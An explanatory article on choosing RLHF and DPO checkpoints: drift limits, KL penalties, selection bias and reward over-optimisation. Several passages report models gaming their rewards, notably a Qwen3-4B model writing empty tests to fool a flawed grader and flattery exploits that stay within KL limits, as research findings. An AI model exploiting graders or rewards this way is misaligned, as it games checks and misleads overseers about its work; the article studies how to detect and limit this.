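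$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; r_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PPL}_t \le a.$$

This combines the two basic rules. When reward peaks before the model reaches the limit, it selects a different checkpoint from the rule that returns the last one inside the limit. In the invented run, reward was 0.61 at 800 updates and 0.59 at 1,000.

| Rule applied to the invented run | Checkpoint returned |
|---|---|
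| Lowest held-out perplexity | 0 (original model) |
| Last checkpoint with perplexity at most 14.4 | 400 |
| Highest reward with perplexity at most 14.4 | 400 |
| Last checkpoint with perplexity at most 25 | 1,000 |
| Highest reward with perplexity at most 25 | 800 |

A strict perplexity limit determines which model is kept. With a loose limit, the choice depends almost entirely on reward, which increases the risk of keeping a model that exploits the reward.

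### Holding KL divergence at a target

Instead of ending a run at a limit, a developer can steer it towards a chosen amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues did this by adjusting the penalty strength $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t).$$

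Here $\pi_t$ is the model at adjustment $t$, $\rho$ is the original model, and $K_\beta$ is 0.1. The first formula gives the gap between the current divergence and the target as a fraction of the target, limited to 20% in either direction. The second raises the penalty when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment. With that target, a divergence of 12 nats gives a relative error of 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. A divergence of 7.6 nats gives an error of −0.05, so $\beta$ falls by 0.5%. Because no adjustment can exceed 2%, $\beta$ takes 35 adjustments to double. This prevents sudden swings in the penalty, but a model that drifts quickly can go well past the target before the penalty is large enough to restrain it.

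The correction can also be too strong. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO started with an adaptive KL penalty strength of 0.05, and its reward began to drop midway through training because the model had moved so far from the original that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but with a much higher KL divergence.

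Few developers now use the controller. Lambert reports that developers have gone back to a small fixed $\beta$ or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, dropped the KL term. Hugging Face deleted the controller when it rewrote its library. Two recent models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were trained without a KL penalty. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapse during training less severe but lowered reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero in the final version.

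Lambert explains that in long tasks with many tool calls, a more pressing problem is that the model generating the text and the model learning from it diverge, and developers now aim their constraints at that gap. Developers can still measure drift without the penalty, but they have one less reason to keep the original model loaded during training. The Kimi recipe has no such penalty, so a developer following it would need to score saved checkpoints against the original model separately.

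### Growth rates and outlying replies

A sudden change in drift can be a warning even when the total is small. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They stopped a trial when

$$\frac{\Delta \text{KL}}{\text{KL}} > \tau_1$$

for $k$ consecutive steps, where $\Delta\text{KL}$ is the latest increase and $\tau_1$ a threshold. They also stopped trials whose training reward fell too quickly or stayed at zero. Their reasoning was that a rapid rise in KL divergence usually means that the model is changing too much between updates, which can make training unstable. They set strict thresholds to avoid stopping promising trials.

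With these stopping rules, the search found settings that gave 88.17% accuracy, compared with 86.35% without them. Both searches also used two other time-saving measures. This supports stopping trials to save computing time for better ones, which is a different purpose from choosing a checkpoint within one run.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. On that path it rises by 21% between steps 10 and 11 but by only 2% between steps 100 and 101. A fixed threshold on this growth rate is therefore strict at the start and lenient later, when over-optimisation is more likely. A developer who wants to limit total drift still needs a separate limit on total KL divergence.

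Another approach looks for replies that are unlike anything the original model would write. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each reply into a list of numbers. The training encourages these numbers to keep what predicts human preference and discard the rest. Their detector then works as follows:

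1. Collect replies from the original model, compress them with InfoRM, and calculate the mean and covariance of the results.
2. Compress each reply from the model in training and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. This distance gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the original model's replies vary little.
3. Compare the squared distance with a chi-squared distribution to obtain a p-value, the probability that a reply from the original model would lie at least that far out.
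4. Report the share of replies with a p-value below 0.01.

If the statistical assumptions hold, the share should be about 1% for the original model. When four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained with an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 had separately labelled replies that showed familiar signs of reward exploitation, such as excessive caution, repetition or wandering off the question. These replies lay much further out than normal ones. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the share jumps.

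A jump is a promising stopping signal because it is easier to recognise than a slow rise in KL divergence. To use it, the developer has to train InfoRM, because outlying replies in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably match the exploitative ones. The tests are weaker evidence about new kinds of exploitation, since GPT-4 was looking for kinds that researchers already knew about.

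### Whether a KL penalty amounts to early stopping

A penalty and a stopping rule both limit drift. If they led to equally good models, a developer could train once without a penalty, save many checkpoints and choose among them, instead of repeating training for each value of $\beta$.

In theory, training with a KL penalty should give more proxy reward than stopping an unpenalised run at the same drift. Suppose $\pi^*$ maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and its divergence is 10 nats. Any other model at 10 nats has the same penalty, so if its reward were higher than that of $\pi^*$, $\pi^*$ would not be the maximum. A penalised run that trains to the optimum therefore has the highest proxy reward available at its level of drift. An unpenalised run is not guaranteed to have that reward when it passes through 10 nats.

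Gao and colleagues found this advantage in practice, but only in the proxy reward. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and its score depended only on how far the model had drifted, whatever the penalty. The penalty made this score level off earlier in training, and they concluded that its effect on quality was akin to early stopping. The extra proxy reward came with no gain in the larger model's score, so it widened the gap between the reward measured in training and the model's quality.

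They had some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also noted that PPO limits how fast the model moves away from its own recent versions, which indirectly slows its drift from the original model, even in their runs without a KL penalty. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

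A reader asked whether they had quantified the equivalence, and how similar a penalised model was to an early-stopped one at the same distance from the original. They replied that they had simply observed the curves overlapping, were less confident in this result than in others in the paper, and had no data to hand on how similar the models were. The second question matters because two models can each be 10 nats from the original and still be very different from each other, and they can have different faults even if their average quality is equal.

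Zheng and colleagues found that only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept PPO stable for long. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, since an unpenalised run may produce checkpoints as good as those from a penalised run before it collapses. But the developer has to save checkpoints often enough to capture the good ones, and needs some way to identify them.

### Limits without a clear basis

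Published limits on KL divergence often rest on experience with one task. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, citing experience that larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats applied to passages of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. At the same rate, a 200-token reply would reach 67 nats, far above the limit of 20.

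The right limit also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than generating many replies and keeping the one with the best score. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward. Some changes in wording increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and one method may make more of these changes than another.

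A developer could better justify the drift limit by collecting human ratings at several levels of drift in a trial run. The limit would hold only for runs with similar reply lengths, reward models and training methods.

### Stopping before drift comes back down

The basic procedure assumes that a model that crosses the limit will stay outside it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted reward against KL divergence during training and found that under standard PPO the divergence rose too far, then fell as training converged. They warn that an early-stopping rule based on a KL target may trigger too soon in such runs. Their method, which spreads the reward over the tokens of a reply instead of giving it all at the end, produced a smoother curve and earned more reward at almost every level of divergence.

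Suppose six checkpoints in a run have KL divergences of 2, 5, 9, 12, 8 and 7 nats, and the limit is 10. A rule with a patience of one ends training at the fourth checkpoint and returns the third. With a patience of two, training continues and the rule eventually returns the sixth. Patience is a partial remedy, since nobody knows in advance how long an overshoot will last. Completing the run and applying the limit afterwards avoids the problem, but uses the computing time that stopping early is partly meant to save.

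### Blocking useful change

Training for reward is supposed to change the model, and a drift limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a deliberately flawed automatic grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, so an empty test scored as well as a correct solution.

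Zhao and colleagues checked the programs with a separate set of real tests. The figures below are averages over four system prompts, the instructions placed before each problem.

| Training | Correct solutions | Solutions exploiting the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

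The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploit but preserved less than a fifth of the gain in accuracy. Under every prompt, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so the exact share is uncertain, but the penalty clearly limited real improvement as well as cheating.

The last row shows a method from Zhao and colleagues. They trained the model under a prompt that cast it as a programmer, but applied the penalty only to what it wrote under its default prompt, which had no system message. This left the model freer to change during the task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exploits became less likely in every context, so training had fewer chances to discover and reinforce them. The result suggests that the choice of prompts in step 1 of the procedure matters more than it might seem. Because they tested a penalty, however, the experiment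 doesn't show whether drift under the default prompt would also work as a stopping signal.

Miao and colleagues found a similar drawback in conversation. They trained Llama2-7B with InfoRM and compared an ordinary KL penalty with a penalty on the distance their detector measures. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the replies of the model with the distance penalty in 57% of comparisons and those of the model with the KL penalty in 13%, with the rest tied. On prompts that tested for harmful replies, the results were closer, at 30% and 24%.

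### Exploits inside the limit

A model's behaviour can change substantially even when drift is small. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change to the model could do this within a small KL budget.

Suppose a reward model overrates flattery, and 5% of the original model's replies flatter the user. If a fine-tuned model produces only those replies, in their original relative proportions, its KL divergence from the original is ln 20, or about 3 nats per reply, which is well below a limit of 8 or 20 nats. If it does this for only one prompt in ten, the average falls to 0.3 nats. The divergence depends on how rarely the original model wrote such replies, not on whether they do harm. Exploits that the original model already produced occasionally are therefore the hardest to detect with a drift limit.

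### When the lowest loss picks the wrong checkpoint

Developers who use DPO often have no reward to follow during training, so they might stop when the loss on held-out preference pairs reaches its minimum. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested how well this minimum indicates quality in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

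They saved a checkpoint after every epoch and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare each checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts with the original model's. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Checkpoints with higher evaluation loss tended to win more often, so stopping at the lowest loss kept a worse model. The experiments used a single random seed, but Ouyang and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch in supervised training.

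Going by the timings that Barla and colleagues report, developers have time to judge every saved checkpoint by its replies. Generating and judging the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters took about 30 minutes on one processor with their method, while an epoch of training on the full dataset took 3.6 hours. They nevertheless conclude that early stopping cannot solve DPO's over-optimisation, on the grounds that developers cannot monitor the quality of replies while training.

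## Selecting the checkpoint with the highest reward: what it gains and how it misleads

In reward-based selection, the developer chooses the saved checkpoint that scores highest on the task, however far the model has drifted. This requires scoring every checkpoint, and the several ways of doing so do not always give the same result.

### The procedure

1. Save checkpoints at fixed intervals until the planned training ends.
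2. Choose the reward, a set of $n$ selection dialogues and the sampling settings. For conversations of several turns, use the same conversation partner throughout, for example one simulated customer.
3. Have every checkpoint reply in all $n$ dialogues and calculate its mean reward.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest mean, using a rule for ties that was fixed in advance.
5. Score that checkpoint again on fresh dialogues that played no part in training or selection, and report this second score.

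In symbols, step 4 returns

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R\left(x_i, y_i^{(t)}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is a selection dialogue, $y_i^{(t)}$ is what checkpoint $t$ writes in it, and $R$ is the reward. In the invented run from the first section, the rule keeps the checkpoint at 800 updates, with a reward of 0.61.

### Whose reward, on which dialogues

The training reward is the easiest score to get because most training software already logs it, but it is a poor basis for comparing checkpoints. Each checkpoint's average comes from a different batch of prompts, and one batch may be easier than another. The model may also have seen the prompts in earlier passes over the data, so a high average may partly reflect familiarity.

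Applying the same reward to held-out dialogues solves both problems, but it requires generating new replies from every checkpoint. It also doesn't correct flaws in the reward itself, because a model that has learned to exploit those flaws will do so in new conversations too.

A second reward, never used in training, may not share those flaws. It could be a reward model trained on ratings from different people, or a different language model acting as judge. But once it is used to choose the checkpoint, it no longer independently measures that checkpoint's quality, so the final assessment needs another judge, preferably people.

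DPO has no separate reward model, so developers need another way to score checkpoints. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training on several preference datasets in turn, with a quarter of each set aside for validation. Each stage keeps the checkpoint that has raised the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the rejected one's in the largest share of validation pairs. Log-probabilities are measured per token so that long replies do not dominate. The chosen checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next stage, so a bad choice affects every later stage.

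### The luck in a maximum

A mean reward from a few hundred dialogues is only an estimate. Suppose a successful dialogue earns 1 and a failed one 0, and a checkpoint succeeds about half the time. On 200 dialogues, the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

Taking the highest of several estimates favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested on a separate set of 200 dialogues, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.054, above the true success rate. A developer who reported that score would be claiming a gain of about five percentage points from choosing among checkpoints that are equally good.

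The error grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the square root of the number of dialogues.

| Equally good checkpoints compared | Apparent gain from luck, 200 dialogues each | Apparent gain from luck, 2,000 dialogues each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

Scoring all checkpoints on the same dialogues reduces this error without requiring more dialogues. An easy or hard set then raises or lowers all the scores together, which cannot affect which checkpoint scores highest. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two checkpoints' results on the same dialogue, the apparent gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, two checkpoints that each succeed half the time and get the same result in 87.5% of dialogues have a correlation of 0.75. With ten such checkpoints, this halves the error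 from 0.054 to 0.027.

Even so, a small lead may be due to chance. In the invented run, the checkpoint at 800 updates had a reward 0.02 higher than the one at 1,000. If those rewards were success rates on 200 shared dialogues, with the same level of agreement, the standard error of the difference would be 0.025, more than the lead itself.

Real checkpoints do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true success rates and $\sigma$ that of the chance errors. If both follow bell curves, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is

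$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the true rewards of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.02. If each checkpoint is scored on a separate set of 200 dialogues, the standard error $\sigma$ is 0.035, and the winner appears to lead the average by 0.063, of which only 0.015 is real. Scoring them all on the same dialogues, with a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, reduces the part of the error that can change the ranking to 0.018. The winner's apparent lead drops to 0.041, but its real lead rises to 0.023, so the selected checkpoint is better on average.

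A fresh test set removes the selection bias from the reported score, because the developer did not use those dialogues to choose the checkpoint. It cannot correct a bad choice, and a score from 200 fresh dialogues still has a standard error of 0.035. The developer also has to accept the result, because switching to the runner-up after a disappointing test would make the test set another selection set.

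Chang and colleagues measured the effect in their 75 supervised runs. They split the test questions in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. On average over 200 splits per run, the chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points ahead on the questions used to choose it but only 0.05 points ahead on the others, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

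### How recent studies choose

Some researchers select checkpoints by reward to guard against reward over-optimisation. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models and used each to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. They scored checkpoints on validation data every 200 steps and kept the one with the highest reward, citing Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation as the reason. This protects against a collapse in the reward itself, but during over-optimisation the proxy reward is by definition still rising, so its peak may come after quality has started to fall.

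Reward was still a useful guide in another experiment by Huo and colleagues, who left out training replies whose reward seemed unreliable and tried five thresholds for doing so. Ordinary PPO had an evaluation reward of 2.10 and a win rate of 57.4%. The threshold that produced the highest reward (2.56) had a win rate of 62.9%, while the highest win rate (63.5%) came with a reward of 2.45. Choosing the threshold by reward would therefore have gained 5.5 of the possible 6.1 percentage points over ordinary PPO. These were separate runs with different settings, though, and differences between checkpoints of one run may be harder to detect.

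A stricter protocol comes from Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, who trained models to recognise implied meaning, such as a remark about a creased shirt that is really a request to iron it. They wanted to avoid both hand-picking a checkpoint and simply taking the last one, so they fixed these rules:

- Training saves a checkpoint after every update.
- The selection set is a new sample of 100 questions from each of six categories, minus any that also appeared in training.
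- Every checkpoint of a model answers the same questions once, at temperature zero.
- The judge that scored correctness during training scores these answers too, with the same threshold.
- The highest accuracy wins, and the later checkpoint wins a tie.

Park and colleagues then tested the selected checkpoint on four benchmarks that shared no items with the selection set, so luck in the selection did not inflate the reported results. The judge was a separate source of error, agreeing with human labels on 80 of 100 examples at the chosen threshold. The same judge supplied the training reward and the scores used to choose the checkpoint, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have done well in both training and selection.

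Their rule for ties is also debatable. They call the later checkpoint more conservative because it has had more training. But if the main worry is that a model will exploit its reward, the earlier checkpoint seems safer because it has had less time to learn how.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, chose their checkpoint after seeing the results. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to follow complicated instructions. A Gemini model supplied the reward by checking each reply against a list of about seven criteria. Every five steps, they scored the model on 81 validation prompts. The mean score was 0.756 at the start, peaked at 0.795 at step 25, and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Training ran for all 50 planned steps, and they reported the checkpoint from step 25.

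They used the same 81 prompts to choose the checkpoint and to measure its gain of 0.039, and they warn that the usual significance test does not account for this. Their reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference between two checkpoints. If the five checkpoints from step 15 to step 35 were equally good, with independent errors, the best of them would look about 0.014 better by luck. This rough estimate is around a third of the gain.

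Rao and Callison-Burch also generated new replies from the original model and the chosen checkpoint, and had GPT-5.4-mini score them. The gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be chance. The number of replies with full marks rose only from 25 to 26, compared with 21 to 30 when Gemini was the judge. Because both the replies and the judge had changed, we can't tell whether the gain shrank because the selection had been lucky or because the model had learned to write replies that Gemini scores highly.

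The same run shows that reward-based selection can catch a failure that drift-based stopping would miss. The KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.003 throughout, even as the score fell far below its starting value. If that figure is per token, it adds up to at most about 4 nats over a 1,452-token reply, the average length in the final epoch. The limits of 8 and 20 nats in the previous section would not have stopped this run, though the checkpoint from step 45 was worse than the original model.

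### Comparison with keeping the last checkpoint

When a run does not collapse, selecting the checkpoint with the highest reward is worthwhile only if it improves on keeping the last checkpoint by enough to justify the extra work. Most direct comparisons of the two methods come from mathematics.

Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO to train three models with about a billion parameters or fewer on three sets of mathematics problems. Each run had ten checkpoints, and they repeated each with three random seeds. They compared several selection rules, including one of their own, called uncertainty-guided selection, which needs only the training logs. It scores a checkpoint in four steps:

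1. Collect the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. For each question, average the negative log-likelihood per token over the model's eight answers. A high value means that the model was unsure.
3. Keep the most uncertain questions, between 3% and 10% of the total in the runs trained on the GSM8K dataset.
4. Average the training reward on those questions.

The reasoning is that success on questions that are hard for the model better predicts how it will do on new problems. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages of the published results over the three models and three training sets.

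| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Highest validation reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Uncertainty-guided selection | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 | 19.9 |

Choosing a checkpoint by training or validation reward did no better than keeping the last one. This may be because the validation questions matched the training sets, whereas most of the tests were harder, so the best checkpoint on validation may not have been the best on the tests.

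Uncertainty-guided selection scored 1.2 points higher on average than the last checkpoint, but the evidence for it is weaker than the average suggests. Most of the lead comes from AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems, and from MATH-500, which Nguyen and colleagues also used to choose the percentage of questions to keep. On the other two tests the lead is 0.4 points or less. The method also scores each checkpoint on only 24 questions, which is 3% of a 100-step window with eight questions per step.

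Chang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning in September 2026. In 60 mathematics runs, they chose checkpoints by accuracy on roughly 300 validation questions and tested them on separate questions. The chosen checkpoints beat the last one by an average of 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Selection helped in 9 of the 19 model and training configurations and hurt in 10. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the average gain was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero.

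Selecting the checkpoint with the full validation set instead of 32 questions raised test accuracy by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 points in commonsense. Subtracting these figures from the gains above shows that selecting with 32 questions did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, by about 0.3 and 0.8 points, so using a small validation set can be worse than simply keeping the last checkpoint.

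The intervals in these results do not rule out small gains from selection. The results also come from stable runs, in which the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy was on average less than a point better than the last one. Rao and Callison-Burch's scores, by contrast, differed by 0.166 between step 25 and step 45, a gap far too large to be chance on 81 prompts. Selection is most valuable when a run goes wrong before it ends, and it adds little among checkpoints near a plateau unless the validation set is large.

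### Validation loss in supervised fine-tuning

The usual alternative to task reward in supervised fine-tuning is validation loss, which ranks checkpoints in the same order as held-out perplexity. Several dialogue developers have deliberately trained past the point where validation loss is lowest. Ouyang and colleagues did so for InstructGPT in 2022 and chose the checkpoint by its reward model score.

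A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a similar decision in *LIMA*, without a reward model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. Perplexity on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, since it rose during training while the replies improved. So they read replies to 50 development prompts and picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. With so few prompts, they could easily have missed the best epoch.

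Replies can improve while the loss rises, partly because the loss depends on the logarithm of each token's probability, so one badly mispredicted token can outweigh many good predictions. Suppose a human reply has ten tokens. An early checkpoint gives each of them a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. A later checkpoint gives nine of them 0.9 and the last one 0.0001, for a perplexity of about 2.8. If each checkpoint sampled a token at those ten positions, the early one would match the human reply five times on average and the later one about eight times. The later checkpoint's overconfidence raises its perplexity sharply, but its replies may still be better.

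Chang and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave worse results than keeping the last checkpoint, by 0.70 points in mathematics and 0.96 points in commonsense. In mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 questions to about 300 changed the result by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.32 points for selection by accuracy. Loss measures something other than accuracy, so measuring it more precisely did little to improve the choice of checkpoint.

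The choice also matters for any reward training that follows, because the supervised checkpoint becomes the original model. In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was often a poor choice for preference training, where the supervised checkpoint is both the starting point and the reference. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate replies, but preference training depends on its ability to distinguish better replies from worse ones.

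Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how far each supervised checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective, without further training. On Zephyr, a popular recipe for training chat models, choosing the original model this way raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer replies, by up to 67.6% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to 16.8%). This is the largest gain they report, so a typical gain would be smaller. Still, it suggests that a poor choice before reward training can hurt performance more than a poor choice among the checkpoints afterwards.

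### When lower perplexity goes with better conversation

The best-known evidence in favour of perplexity comes from Google's Meena chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They scored each version of the chatbot by averaging the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, compared with 86% for people.

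The Meena result is compatible with the findings from InstructGPT and LIMA because the comparisons were different. The Meena versions differed in size, architecture and length of training. A model that predicts human conversation much better than another has probably learned more about conversation, which improves its replies. Late checkpoints from one supervised run share the same architecture and data, and much of the difference in their perplexity can come from growing confidence. A strong relationship across very different models can also disappear within the narrow range of a single run.

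The ratings also differed. Nearly all human replies make sense and are specific, so a model that imitates people closely will tend to score well on both qualities. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers instead judged how well a reply carried out an instruction, which many plausible human replies would do badly.

Perplexity is therefore more useful for choosing between two chatbots trained to imitate conversation than for choosing an epoch within one run. Reward training does not aim only to imitate people, so a rise in perplexity may come from new tactics as well as worse English, as with Lewis and colleagues' negotiator.

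## Reward over-optimisation: why the highest-scoring checkpoint can be a worse one

During reward over-optimisation, the proxy reward rises while true quality falls, so the highest-scoring checkpoint may be worse than one saved much earlier, even if every score is exact. Scoring checkpoints on more dialogues reduces random error in the comparison, but it doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

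### How a proxy misleads

A reward model is trained on few examples of the replies that the original model rarely writes, so its scores for them are less reliable and sometimes too high. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) traces reward exploitation to these overestimates. They matter because training raises the probability of high-scoring replies, which steers the model towards those that the reward model overrates.

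Gao and colleagues give reply length as an example. Suppose the longer answer is always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model then scores longer answers higher without limit, so the dialogue model learns to write answers far longer than any in those comparisons and far longer than people would want.

Random noise in the proxy would not make quality fall as the proxy score rises. If a reply's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the score exaggerates the gain in quality, but the highest-scoring reply still has the highest expected quality. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the model produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues use this argument to conclude that such noise could not explain their results.

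### A large reward model in place of people

Following true quality through a whole training run would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a "gold" reward model play the part of people:

1. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where it had learned from human rankings.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always preferred the one to which it gave the higher score.
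3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. A dialogue model with 1.2 billion parameters then pursued a high score from one of the proxies, either through PPO without a KL penalty or through best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one the proxy likes best.
5. The gold model scored the results. The original model's average was set at 0, and one unit was the standard deviation of the gold scores.

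One of their test prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy ranked "A sponge" best of 10 replies, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Its best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold model only approximates human judgement, and most people would prefer the sponge.

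Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is known exactly, as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula by predicting scores in advance, and it probably fails very close to the original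 model, where its slope is infinite.

### Where quality peaks

Quality under reinforcement learning peaks where the slope of the second curve is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Substituting this back gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, at a distance of $e\,d^*$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large there as at the peak, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

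For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest reward works badly on this curve if the reward comes from the proxy. The proxy score keeps rising after quality peaks, so this rule selects the last checkpoint, and a longer run makes the choice worse. Without a penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so if quality peaks after 1,000 updates, the whole gain is gone after about 2,700.

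Drift-based stopping works well even if the limit is only near the peak. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the peak gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%. However, a small change in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha$ still at 1, the peak is at 7 nats for a $\beta$ of 0.5 and at 106 nats for a $\beta$ of 0.3. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so a limit that suited one reward model could be far too strict for a larger one. The size of the dialogue model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence against the same proxy. This suggests that developers could find a limit on a small model and use it on a larger one, though two sizes are weak evidence.

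The proxy score does not show where quality peaks. It rises past that point without a visible bend, and at large distances it grows roughly linearly with $d$. Gao and colleagues tried to model the proxy scores as they had the gold scores but could not find a satisfactory fit.

A developer could instead have people rate a few early checkpoints, fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and calculate the peak, but the ratings would have to be very accurate. In the illustration, the exact gains at 4 and 9 nats (1.45 and 1.68) give the true peak of 20 nats. If the second rating is too high by 0.1, the estimate rises to 51 nats. Rating checkpoints on both sides of the suspected peak is safer than extrapolating from early ones.

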